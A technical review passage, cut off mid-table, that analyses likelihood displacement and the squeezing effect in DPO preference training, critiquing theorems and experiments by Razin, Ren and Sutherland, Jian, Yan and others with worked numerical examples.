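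The falls in the table are not necessarily measured from the start of training. Razin and colleagues also list the tokens that had gained the most probability by steps 5, 25 and 100. In OLMo-1B's "Yes" over "No" runs, "Yes" had gained 0.87 by step 5 and was still 0.18 above its starting value at step 100. Together with the fall in the table, this implies that "Yes" started near 0.09, rose to 0.96 and fell back to 0.27. In four of the six settings with DPO after fine-tuning, the chosen token finished more likely than it began.

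Those four would not count as displacement if we compared the model only before and after training. Razin and colleagues' theory counts any fall in the chosen token's probability as displacement, because the loss is falling the whole time. That is reasonable, since a developer might have started or stopped training at any of those points. But it means the experiments are better evidence that the chosen token's probability can fall during training than evidence of where it ends up.

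The most extreme case is the Llama-3-8B base model trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". By step 25, the probability of "certain" with a leading space had risen by 0.93, and that of "Sure" had fallen to its lowest point, nearly zero. By step 100, the probability of "Sure" was 0.99 higher than at the start.

### Other spellings of the chosen word

Many of the tokens that gained probability were other forms of the chosen word. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front. A reader would hardly notice which one the model used, but the loss counts only one as the chosen response.

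The largest fall in the chosen token's probability after fine-tuning, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless in this way. It happened when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and by step 100 three other forms of "yes" had gained a total of 0.97. When OLMo-1B was trained on the same pair, two forms with a leading space gained a total of 0.73, and "Yes" itself gained 0.18. Both models became more likely to answer yes, even though the probability of "Yes" had dropped from its peak.

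Theorem 2 may explain why other spellings of "Yes" gain probability. Tokens that differ only in spelling tend to have similar unembeddings, so a direction $d$ that favours "Yes" over "No" usually favours other spellings of "Yes" too. Some of these may have a larger inner product with $d$ than "Yes" does, in which case they can overtake it even from a very low starting probability.

### Tokens with the opposite meaning

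Tokens that mean the opposite of the chosen token gained mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The clearest case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 5, "Yes" was among the three largest gainers in all eight runs, with an average gain of 0.40. Forms of "yes" with a leading space also gained a lot in about half the runs, while "No" was among the top three in only four.

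This shift did not last. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained a combined 0.99, leaving about 1% for all other tokens, including "Yes". The IPO runs went through the same sequence more slowly. "Yes" was up by 0.05 at step 5 and by 0.50 at step 25, but by step 100 the two forms of "no" had nearly all the probability.

The theorem allows for such a sequence if "no" with a leading space has a larger inner product with $d$ than "Yes" but starts out far less likely. "Yes" would then take most of the freed probability at first, and "no" would overtake it later. Razin and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

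In the other two models, the opposites that gained were less consistent:

- Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never": after fine-tuning, "Yeah" gained 0.13 in one run of ten. On the base model, "Yes" was a top gainer in seven runs of ten by step 5, with an average gain of 0.40. With IPO, "Yeah" gained 0.45 by step 25 and was a top gainer in six runs. In all three versions, "No" had gained more than 0.8 by step 100.
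- Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes": after fine-tuning, "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each made the top three in one run of five by step 5, with gains between 0.11 and 0.34. On the base model, the notable gainers were all harmless.

Some tokens that gained probability were neither harmless variants of the preferred answer nor its opposite. When the Gemma-2B base model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Something" rose by 0.33 by step 5, and it was a top gainer in four of nine runs.

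The opposites mostly gained early and then receded, but the early steps may be the more relevant ones in practice. DPO usually makes only a few passes over a dataset, so each pair gets a handful of updates rather than a hundred in a row. Updates from other pairs also change the model, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Still, a gain that disappears after 25 steps on the same prompt could easily remain in a model trained on that prompt only once.

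### Why the difference between two words can favour a third

Razin and colleagues explain why tokens with the opposite meaning can gain probability by splitting $d$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The second part comes entirely from the rejected token. If it is large, $h$ moves mostly at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding, and tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of that movement gain probability. Unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, so these tokens can be unrelated to the chosen token or even mean the opposite.

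They measured both parts for all six pairs, and the right-angled part was longer every time. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the other part. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the lengths were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

In the worked example, the part at right angles to "No" has a length of 2.93 and the part along "No" has a length of 0.65. The part along "No" points away from it, because the unembedding of "Never" extends further in the direction of "No" than the unembedding of "No" itself. Both parts contribute to the gain in "Yes". The unembedding of "Yes" has an inner product of 6 with $d$, of which about 2.9 comes from the right-angled part and 3.1 from the part along "No". The lengths alone don't show this because they have no sign.

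The measured lengths also don't predict which pairs produce opposites. In OLMo-1B, the right-angled part was 1.3 times as long as the other part for "Yes" over "No" and 1.4 times as long for "No" over "Never". These ratios are nearly the same, but only "No" over "Never" shifted probability to an opposite. In Gemma-2B, the ratio for "Yes" over "No" was 2.7, and the tokens that gained after fine-tuning were forms of "yes". A long right-angled part allows unrelated tokens to gain, but the direction of $d$ determines which ones do.

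A direct test would compute $\langle W_z,d\rangle$ for every token in the vocabulary and check whether the tokens with the largest values are the ones that gained probability. Razin and colleagues report the lengths but not this ranking. The test would take very little computation with open models and would show how much of the observed shift the theorem explains.

### What the assumptions leave out

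Razin and colleagues' theorems depend most on the assumption that $h$ moves freely. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) uses the same assumption to study ordinary language-model training, on the grounds that a sufficiently expressive network could produce whatever embeddings minimise the loss. That is a reasonable argument about where long training ends up, but Razin and colleagues need a stronger one because their theorems concern the direction of each step.

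In a real network, a step changes the weights, and $h$ follows. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the network's weights, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=g\,JJ^\top d$$

The free-embedding model replaces $JJ^\top$ with the identity matrix. With the true matrix, the tokens that gain are those aligned with $JJ^\top d$. These may differ from the tokens aligned with $d$, because $JJ^\top$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the architecture.

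The theory and the experiments also differ in the optimiser. The theorems assume gradient descent with tiny steps, but the experiments used RMSProp, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling also changes the direction in which $h$ moves.

When training uses more than one prompt, the preference pairs affect each other through the shared unembeddings. Razin and colleagues also prove that when two prompts have hidden embeddings with a positive inner product, training on the first pushes the model toward the first prompt's chosen token on the second as well. These inner products were positive for all the Persona prompts they used. A token can therefore gain probability on one prompt because it was the chosen response to another.

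Longer responses are harder to analyze because each position has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but they say it is difficult to describe in general which responses gain probability or whether the shift is harmless.

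## Does the probability collect on the model's likeliest output?

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a rule that would work for long responses without any geometry. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, even paraphrases of the chosen response. They argue that the missing probability goes to the output that was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. They prove this for a very simple kind of model, but extending the result to DPO on a real model is difficult.

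### What happens when training only pushes down

The proof concerns multi-class logistic regression, where a model picks one label from a list by applying a softmax to logits that it computes from fixed features. In the notation of the last section, $h$ stays still and only the unembeddings move. Suppose one gradient step lowers the log-probability of the rejected output and does nothing else. It changes the logit of each output $i$ by

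$$\Delta z_i=\eta\left(\pi_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y^-]\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size (which absorbs the squared length of the feature vector), and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for the rejected output and 0 for all others. The rejected output's logit falls, and every other output's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The other logits rise because the softmax divides by a sum over all outputs, so increasing that sum makes the rejected output less likely. Raising a logit increases the sum most when its output already has a high probability.

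Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor, $e^{\Delta z_i}$, and divided by the average factor, weighted by the old probabilities. The most likely output other than the rejected one has the largest factor, which is above the average, so its probability rises whatever the step size. Ren and Sutherland present this rise and the fall of the rejected output's probability as guaranteed, and the rest of the squeezing effect as trends.

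Suppose a model completes "Tomorrow will be" with "sunny" at probability 0.60, "cloudy" at 0.25, "rainy" at 0.10 and "snowy" at 0.05. A step of size 1 that pushes down "snowy" changes their logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95, respectively. The probabilities become about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. Only "sunny" gains, and its gain of 0.108 is nearly three times what "snowy" lost. The rest comes from "cloudy" and "rainy", which lose 0.07 between them even though their logits rose.

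For small steps, an output gains only if its probability is above a threshold of $\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi(y^-)$, which is 0.385 in this example. The sum of squares is large when the distribution is peaked, so only the top output can exceed the threshold, while in a flat distribution nearly every output can. If the four words start at 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the same push on the last word raises all three others, and the likeliest gets only 36% of what the last one loses. The share that goes to the likeliest output therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, although Ren and Sutherland list it as guaranteed that the lost probability goes "largely" there.

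They also describe a trend in which an unlikely rejected output makes the squeeze worse, with the most likely output gaining more and the others losing more. The weather example shows only the second effect. Pushing down "cloudy" instead of "snowy" raises "sunny" by a larger amount, 0.195, but 84% of that gain comes from "cloudy" itself. When "snowy" is pushed down, 65% of the gain comes from other words. An unlikely rejected output has little probability to lose, so most of the loss falls on other outputs. This matters for off-policy data, where both responses come from another source and are often unlikely under the model being trained.

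### DPO also pushes up

In this simple model, the push up on the chosen output undoes the squeeze. A step that raises the chosen output's log-probability changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\left(\mathbf{1}[i=y^+]-\pi_i\right)$$

which lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. When the two steps are added, the $\pi_i$ terms cancel. The chosen logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected one falls by $\eta$ and the others stay where they were.

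If "rainy" is the chosen word, the four probabilities become about 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02. The probability of "rainy" more than doubles, while "sunny" and "cloudy" each lose 12% of theirs, so "sunny" gets no advantage from being the most likely word.

Squeezing faces a serious objection as an explanation of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues place Ren and Sutherland's work among earlier analyses of simpler settings, such as linear models. They also show that in exactly this case, where the hidden embedding is fixed, training on one single-token pair never lowers the chosen token's probability. A model with this property cannot explain why the chosen output becomes less likely.

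Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect "can become more complicated" when both pushes are considered and the model writes responses token by token. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) returns to the same fixed-feature model. It treats the chosen term as an ordinary gradient step and the rejected term as a step with a negative learning rate, which makes it easier to study the push down by itself. The cancellation still applies if both steps act on the same features with equal strength. The paper justifies the simplified model on the grounds that several of the same phenomena appear when people fine-tune real language models, but this doesn't show that they have the same cause.

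### How the squeeze could come back

In a real network, the hidden embedding moves too, but for a pair of single-token responses this is not enough to make probability collect on the likeliest token again. The updates for the preferred and dispreferred responses start from the same prompt, so their terms proportional to probability still cancel. This leaves an update along the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings, which can favour a token that started out very unlikely.

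One result from the Persona prompts fits this reading. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", three other forms of "yes" gained a combined 0.97 in probability. Their combined probability before training was therefore at most 0.03, so probably none of them was the model's most likely output at that point.

Longer responses are different because the two pushes mostly act in different contexts. Suppose the chosen response is "I can't discuss that" and the rejected one is "I won't talk about it". After "I", both pushes act on the same next-word distribution, and the terms proportional to probability cancel. After "I won't", only the downward push on "talk" acts. Nothing offsets it, so that push raises the probability of whichever other word is likeliest.

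By itself, that changes only how the model continues after "I won't", but the effect reaches the chosen response through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland describe this with the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a gradient step in one context changes the logits in another. The change at any position is the sum of the upward pushes from the chosen response and the downward pushes from the rejected one, each multiplied by its own kernel. If the kernels differ, the pushes don't fully cancel.

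Razin and colleagues' theorem for longer responses has a similar form and uses inner products between the hidden embeddings at different positions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products between different responses were positive. In a model with fixed features, a positive inner product means that pushing a word down in one context also pushes it down in the other.

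The pushes can also differ in size. Each update raises a chosen token's logit, or lowers a rejected token's, by one minus the token's probability, times the step size. A chosen token with probability 0.9 therefore gets a push up of 0.1, while a rejected token with probability 0.05 gets a push down of 0.95. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO would widen this gap. DPO also multiplies its gradient by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, but the factor is the same for both responses in a pair, so it doesn't correct the imbalance.

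*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that handle both images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small. DPO's shrinking factor often fails to suppress their gradient, which stays disproportionately large and noisy. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated downward push rather than to preference optimisation itself. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent".

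An imbalance could bring the squeeze back. In the weather example, suppose "rainy" gets one push up, while four positions in the rejected response push "snowy" down. For simplicity, assume all four positions have the same next-word probabilities and affect this one at full strength.

| Step | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy (chosen) | Snowy (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
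| One push down | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| One push down, one up | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Four pushes down, one up | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |

With four pushes down, "sunny" gains probability from all three other words, and the chosen word, "rainy", falls despite its push up. With three, "rainy" would still rise slightly, to 0.12. So even with fixed features, the chosen token can lose probability once the responses have more than one token. But the assumptions favor the squeezing effect, and the example shows only that this can happen. How often the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones in a real model has to be measured.

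### A theorem about the likeliest output

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim a more general result in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. Their Theorem 2 covers one DPO step on any network, without assuming fixed features or single-token responses. According to the theorem, if the chosen response loses probability in that step, the rejected one does not gain any, and the lost mass "primarily flows" to the highest-probability output, $y^*$. If only the rejected response is known to lose probability, the mass goes to the chosen response or to $y^*$, depending on their starting probabilities and on how similar their gradients are.

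They start from a formula that holds for any response when the step is small. Writing $g_y$ for the gradient of the log-probability of $y$ with respect to the model's weights, and $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, they get

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\beta(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\langle g_y,\;g_+-g_-\rangle$$

where $1-\sigma$ is the factor that shrinks as the margin grows. A response gains if its gradient is better aligned with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's. Its current probability affects how much it gains or loses, but not which of the two happens. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect that the likeliest output will gain just because it is the likeliest.

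The proof instead reaches $y^*$ by elimination. When the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall, the total probability of all other outputs must rise. Jian and colleagues assume that each of these outputs except $y^*$ has a probability close to zero and a gradient unlike those of the training pair, so that changes in its probability are negligible. This leaves only $y^*$ to receive the mass, so the conclusion depends entirely on ruling out every other destination by assumption.

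Jian and colleagues defend it by arguing that the chosen and rejected responses are the most probable outputs. That may be roughly true for one-word answers, but not for ordinary responses. A typical held-out response in the zephyr-7b-beta log started with a probability of around $10^{-110}$, so a pair of them together with the single likeliest response would probably hold very little of the total. Nearly all the probability is spread across the outputs that the proof ignores, each of which has a negligible share.

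The details also need some repair:

- The theorem defines $y^*$ as the highest-probability output, while the proof uses the next-highest after the training pair. The proof's version must be the intended one, since the chosen response could itself be the likeliest output, and it cannot both fall and gain.
- To show that the rejected response falls too, the proof relies on an earlier corollary that the chosen response's change in probability is never below the rejected one's. The derivation of that corollary reverses an inequality when $g_+$ and $g_-$ have a positive inner product, as they must whenever the chosen response falls. The corollary can fail: with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 and gradients of (1, 0) and (2, 1), the chosen response loses over 150 times as much probability as the rejected one. The rejected response does still fall, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality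 without the corollary.
- In the case where only the rejected response is known to fall, the formula for $y^*$ contains $\|g_{y^*}\|^2$ where the general formula has $\langle g_{y^*},g_+\rangle$. This treats $y^*$ as if training were pushing it up directly.

Jian and colleagues tested the theorem on one question, "11 × 12 = ?", with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They sampled 500 responses and used the five most probable correct ones as the chosen set and five incorrect ones as the rejected set. The model's likeliest output, $y^*$, was in neither set. During DPO, the log-probability of $y^*$ rose, as did the average for the chosen set, while the average for the rejected set fell.

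That result agrees with the case in which the rejected response becomes less likely. It does not test the claim about likelihood displacement, because the chosen set became more likely and the claim is about chosen responses that become less likely. They report only the averages for the chosen and rejected sets and the value for $y^*$, so we cannot tell whether $y^*$ gained more than other responses outside the data. In a separate run with the same model, the probability of the chosen response rose slowly and then fell, but their curves for that run do not include $y^*$.

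### Tracking the likeliest tokens in fine-tuned models

Ren and Sutherland's experiments come closer to a test, because in them the chosen responses did fall. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 random examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They then took 500 of the training prompts and measured the log-probability of many kinds of response to them every 25 updates:

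- the chosen and rejected responses
- two kinds of paraphrase of each, which ChatGPT wrote
- chosen responses to other prompts, both from the training set and from the test set
- a random English sentence, a random string of words and the chosen response with its words shuffled

During ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, their probability rose steadily, while that of several related texts rose a little and then fell. During DPO, everything on the list became less likely. Among the chosen and rejected responses and their paraphrases, the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its paraphrases, then paraphrases of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response itself, which DPO directly pushes up. So the pushes spread to similar text, as expected from the kernel. But Ren and Sutherland doubt that this spread is strong enough to drag down nearly everything so quickly, and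 they propose squeezing as the explanation.

They tested this directly by measuring what they call the greedy response. At each position, they fed the model the prompt and the chosen response up to that point, found the token with the highest probability and recorded its log-probability. Over eight passes of DPO, the sum across positions rose from −113 to −63 nats. In a 100-token response, that would raise the typical top token's probability from about 0.32 to about 0.53. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during ordinary fine-tuning.

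This shows that next-token distributions along the chosen responses became much more peaked. It does not show that the outputs that were most likely before training gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland identified the top token again at each measurement. Suppose the top token at some position starts at 0.6 and another token later replaces it at 0.9. The greedy score rises even though the original top token has lost probability. The measurement would look much the same if the unembeddings had determined which token gained probability. Recording the top tokens before DPO and tracking their probabilities throughout training could separate the two explanations.

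Each token in the greedy response is the model's top choice after a stretch of the chosen response, not after the earlier greedy tokens, so the model would not write this response on its own. At many positions, the top token may also be the chosen token. The results describe contexts along the chosen response, but the argument about longer responses suggests that squeezing should be strongest along the rejected one.

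Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall more steeply when the model has had more fine-tuning before DPO. Squeezing would predict this, since longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked. The argument from the average log-ratio would also predict it, because it holds that a reference model that already fits the chosen responses leaves their probabilities little room to rise.

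If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response likelier before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by first fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then running DPO. The other responses lost probability more slowly than in the standard pipeline, and the greedy score rose more slowly. The score also dropped sharply at the start of DPO, because the rejected response was by then at the peak of the distribution and DPO pushed down the top tokens themselves.

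For models with two passes of initial fine-tuning, they also asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare answers from the two pipelines. The table gives the share of comparisons that the modified pipeline won.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected responses, and better afterwards. This is the best support for squeezing in long responses, because Ren and Sutherland changed the supposed cause and the measurements shifted in the direction they had predicted. But the extra fine-tuning changes more than the probability of the rejected response, so the win rates are not enough to show that reduced squeezing caused the improvement.

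Squeezing caused by lowering the probability of unlikely responses poorly explains why Razin and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused less often after training. The model itself had generated both responses in each pair, so the rejected ones were not especially unlikely. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Refusing was by far the model's most likely kind of response before training, yet more than half of its share shifted to compliance.

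## Does the probability reach responses absent from the data?

Squeezing would send displaced mass to text the model already favoured. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) claim instead that as DPO training continues, the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, which then disperses at random over responses outside the preference data. They call these responses "out-of-distribution", though they apply the term to any response that appears in no preference pair.

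For one of their datasets, they sampled eight answers to each maths question from a model and paired the best with the worst. The other six answers are not in the training data, but they come from the same distribution as the two in the pair.

### The gradient argument

Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss for a single pair with respect to the two probabilities. With $\rho$ for the chosen-to-rejected ratio, as before, the derivatives are

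$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{s}{\pi^+},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi^-}=\frac{s}{\pi^-},\qquad s=\frac{\beta}{1+(\rho_\theta/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}}$$

As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability goes to infinity (for $\beta$ below 1), while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing the rejected response and can no longer steer the chosen one. The chosen response's probability then tends to fall too, because the two responses share many tokens and patterns. Unseen responses must gain whatever probability the pair loses.

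The imbalance arises because the derivatives are taken with respect to the probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights, and a small change in the weights changes a probability by that probability times the change in its logarithm. This cancels the $1/\pi$ in each derivative, so the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size, $s$, and opposite signs. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference model made the two responses equally likely, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.12 and 0.0012. The derivatives with respect to the probabilities are −0.32 and +32, but those with respect to the log-probabilities are −0.039 and +0.039.

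Yan and colleagues similarly find in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens have the same scale for both responses, but they maintain that the imbalance still matters over a whole sequence. They also argue that reward models don't have this problem because the reward-model loss pushes the two rewards equally hard, but the DPO loss also pushes its two implicit rewards equally hard.

So the derivatives don't explain why the chosen response's probability falls. The shared tokens and patterns have to explain it, but the argument doesn't show how. It also gives no reason to think the gains are random.

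### A network with ten responses

To show the effect in isolation, Yan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were chosen, one per prompt, four were rejected, and two appeared in no pair. The chosen and rejected responses each started at a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the probability of the chosen responses first rose, then fell over a long run, and the average probability of the two unseen responses rose.

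They then imitated off-policy data by starting the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both at a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.12. Because the probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, this also raises the starting probabilities of the unseen responses. The last column shows these values, assuming all four responses in a group start at the stated value.

| Imitated data | Each chosen | Each rejected | Each unseen |
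|---|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Off-policy chosen, on-policy rejected | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| On-policy chosen, off-policy rejected | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Both off-policy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

When any of the data is off-policy, the unseen responses are the network's most likely outputs before DPO begins, so squeezing could explain any probability they gain. They start out as the least likely only when all the data is on-policy. In that case, Yan and colleagues describe the dispersion as minimal, and the best response reached a probability of about 0.6.

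The design also makes it hard to say what "random" means. The DPO gradient does not update the output weights for responses 9 and 10, so their logits can change only through the hidden layers, which all the prompts share. The result depends on how those layers happen to change. *Rethinking DPO* describes a similar toy experiment with a randomly initialised network and four prompts, each with four responses, two of them unseen. DPO failed to suppress unseen responses on two of the four prompts, which is consistent with the outcome depending on the details of the network.

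Both papers warn that their toy setups exaggerate what happens in practice. Yan and colleagues note that real DPO runs use each preference pair only a few times, and they suggest treating the responses in their toy setup as tokens, which recur many times in training.

### Mixing on-policy and off-policy data

Yan and colleagues tested the same four combinations on two chat models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, with 5,826 pairs built from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The on-policy responses came from the 33B model, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy data, they used the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and responses from a weaker model, Qwen-7B, as rejected ones.

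GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 on 2,000 MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a held-out test of 1,072 problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks, which require a correct result and correct working.

| Training data | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
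| Both on-policy | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Off-policy chosen, on-policy rejected | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| On-policy chosen, off-policy rejected | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Both off-policy | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

On-policy data did best or tied for best in every column. The advantage is clear for the 13B model but much less clear for the 33B model, where each score has a sampling error of about one point. If we also count answers with a correct result but weaker working, fully off-policy data gave the 33B model its best MATH score, 38.1% against 37.5%.

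"On-policy" is also a loose description for the 13B model, since it trained on the 33B model's answers. Yan and colleagues justify this by saying that the two models produce similar text because they shared training data. But the 13B model assigned those answers an average log-probability of −0.92 nats per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model.

The change in log-probability during training is more telling. The next table gives it in nats per token.

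| Training data | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Off-policy chosen, on-policy rejected | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| On-policy chosen, off-policy rejected | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Both off-policy | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The chosen and rejected responses fell together only with fully on-policy data, which produced the best models. With the other three mixtures, DPO raised the chosen responses and lowered the rejected ones as intended, and the models mostly did worse. If a joint fall is the sign of dispersion, as Yan and colleagues define it, dispersion can't explain those worse scores. (Unseen responses may have gained in those runs too, since a few thousand long responses hold so little probability that their own rise or fall says almost nothing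 about the rest.)

Yan and colleagues explain the ranking by how fast the probability of the rejected responses fell, which was slowest with on-policy data. That explanation doesn't hold up among the other mixtures. With two of them, the 33B model's rejected responses fell by similar amounts, 0.073 and 0.078 nats per token, but its SuperCLUE scores were 72.2% and 80.2%. The researchers also tested a version of DPO with a smaller coefficient on the rejected response, meant to slow the fall. It improved the 33B model's scores by 0.1 to 1.0 points, which is within the sampling error.

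### Closing the gap between the data and the model

Xu and colleagues studied the same question by instead bringing the model and the data closer together. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each question has two answers labeled for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

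Before DPO, 41.6% of the model's answers were safe. DPO raised this only to 55.4% and made the answers less helpful. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe answers and ran DPO on the result. The safety rate reached 71.8%, and the helpfulness score rose from −4.19 to −1.62. They attribute the improvement to the smaller gap between the preference data and the model's own answers.

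Part of it may reflect a safer starting point. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, probably the one trained on safe answers. If so, DPO raised that model's safety rate by about 20 points, compared with 14 for the Alpaca model.

Their other changes to the data helped as well:

- Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safety rate to 80.8%. Removing the pairs with two safe answers as well took it to 95.8%, at a large cost in helpfulness.
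- Sampling new answers from the fine-tuned model, labelling them with a reward model and repeating DPO gave 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

The repeated sampling is decent evidence that data closer to the model's own output make DPO safer, though it also adds new labels. The filtering result has other possible explanations. The remaining pairs all contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so every pair trains the model to prefer safe answers. Two answers with the same label may also be more alike, and Razin and colleagues' theory links similarity within a pair to displacement. None of these scores shows which responses gained probability.

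In another experiment, Xu and colleagues did look at the output. They used DPO to train the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. The model had solved 15.2% of the test problems before this training. After one pass it solved none, and it wrote many "meaningless code snippets". The snippets presumably resemble neither the correct nor the incorrect programs in the data, so here probability seems to have reached text that is out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense.

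### The summed probability of the pair

*Rethinking DPO* appears to measure this more directly. It reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, was trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, while the logarithm of the sum of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities was recorded. The sum fell steadily under DPO. The paper calls it the "in-distribution probability", argues that the probability of similar responses probably fell too, and concludes that out-of-distribution responses gained probability.

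The sum adds very little information to the two separate curves. The logarithm of the summed probabilities exceeds the logarithm of the larger one by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, so when the log-probabilities are in the negative hundreds, it is effectively the log-probability of the more likely response. Two long responses also hold almost no probability mass to begin with, so a fall in their probabilities frees almost no mass.

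The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that what happens to the preference pair also happens to similar responses, which is plausible. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases lost probability, but so did random sentences and answers to other prompts, which are very different from the responses in the data for a given prompt.

The model certainly changed, since its average KL divergence from the reference model reached 372 nats after far more passes than a normal run would use. But *Rethinking DPO* shows only one sample answer per method, so the displaced probability could have gone to nonsense, to good answers in a different style, or to the answer the model already favoured.

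### A formula for any third response

Razin and colleagues derive how fast any third response $z$ gains or loses probability when the model trains on a single pair of long responses. Their Theorem 7 uses the same free-embedding model as their results for single tokens. It assumes that $z$, the chosen response and the rejected response all begin with different tokens. Write $h^z_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of $z$, and $h^+_j$ and $h^-_j$ for those at position $j$ of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

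$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=g\Big[c+\langle W_{z_1},\,W_{y^+_1}-W_{y^-_1}\rangle+\sum_{k,j}b^+_{kj}\langle h^z_k,h^+_j\rangle-\sum_{k,j}b^-_{kj}\langle h^z_k,h^-_j\rangle\Big]$$

The term $c$ is the same for every $z$. The next term is the single-token rule applied to the opening token. The two sums compare every position in $z$ with every position in the training responses. Extra terms generally raise the probability of $z$ if it shares its opening with the chosen response, and lower it if $z$ shares its opening with the rejected one.

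The coefficients $b$ lie between −2 and 2. Let $p$ be the next-token distribution at position $k$ of $z$, and $q$ the one at position $j$ of the rejected response. Multiplying out the definition gives

$$b^-_{kj}=\mathbf{1}[z_k=y^-_j]-q(z_k)-p(y^-_j)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Suppose both positions have the same three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the rejected response uses the second. The coefficient then depends on which token $z$ uses:

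| Token in $z$ | Probability | $b^-$ | Effect on $z$ if the embeddings align |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest token | 0.90 | −0.135 | Gains |
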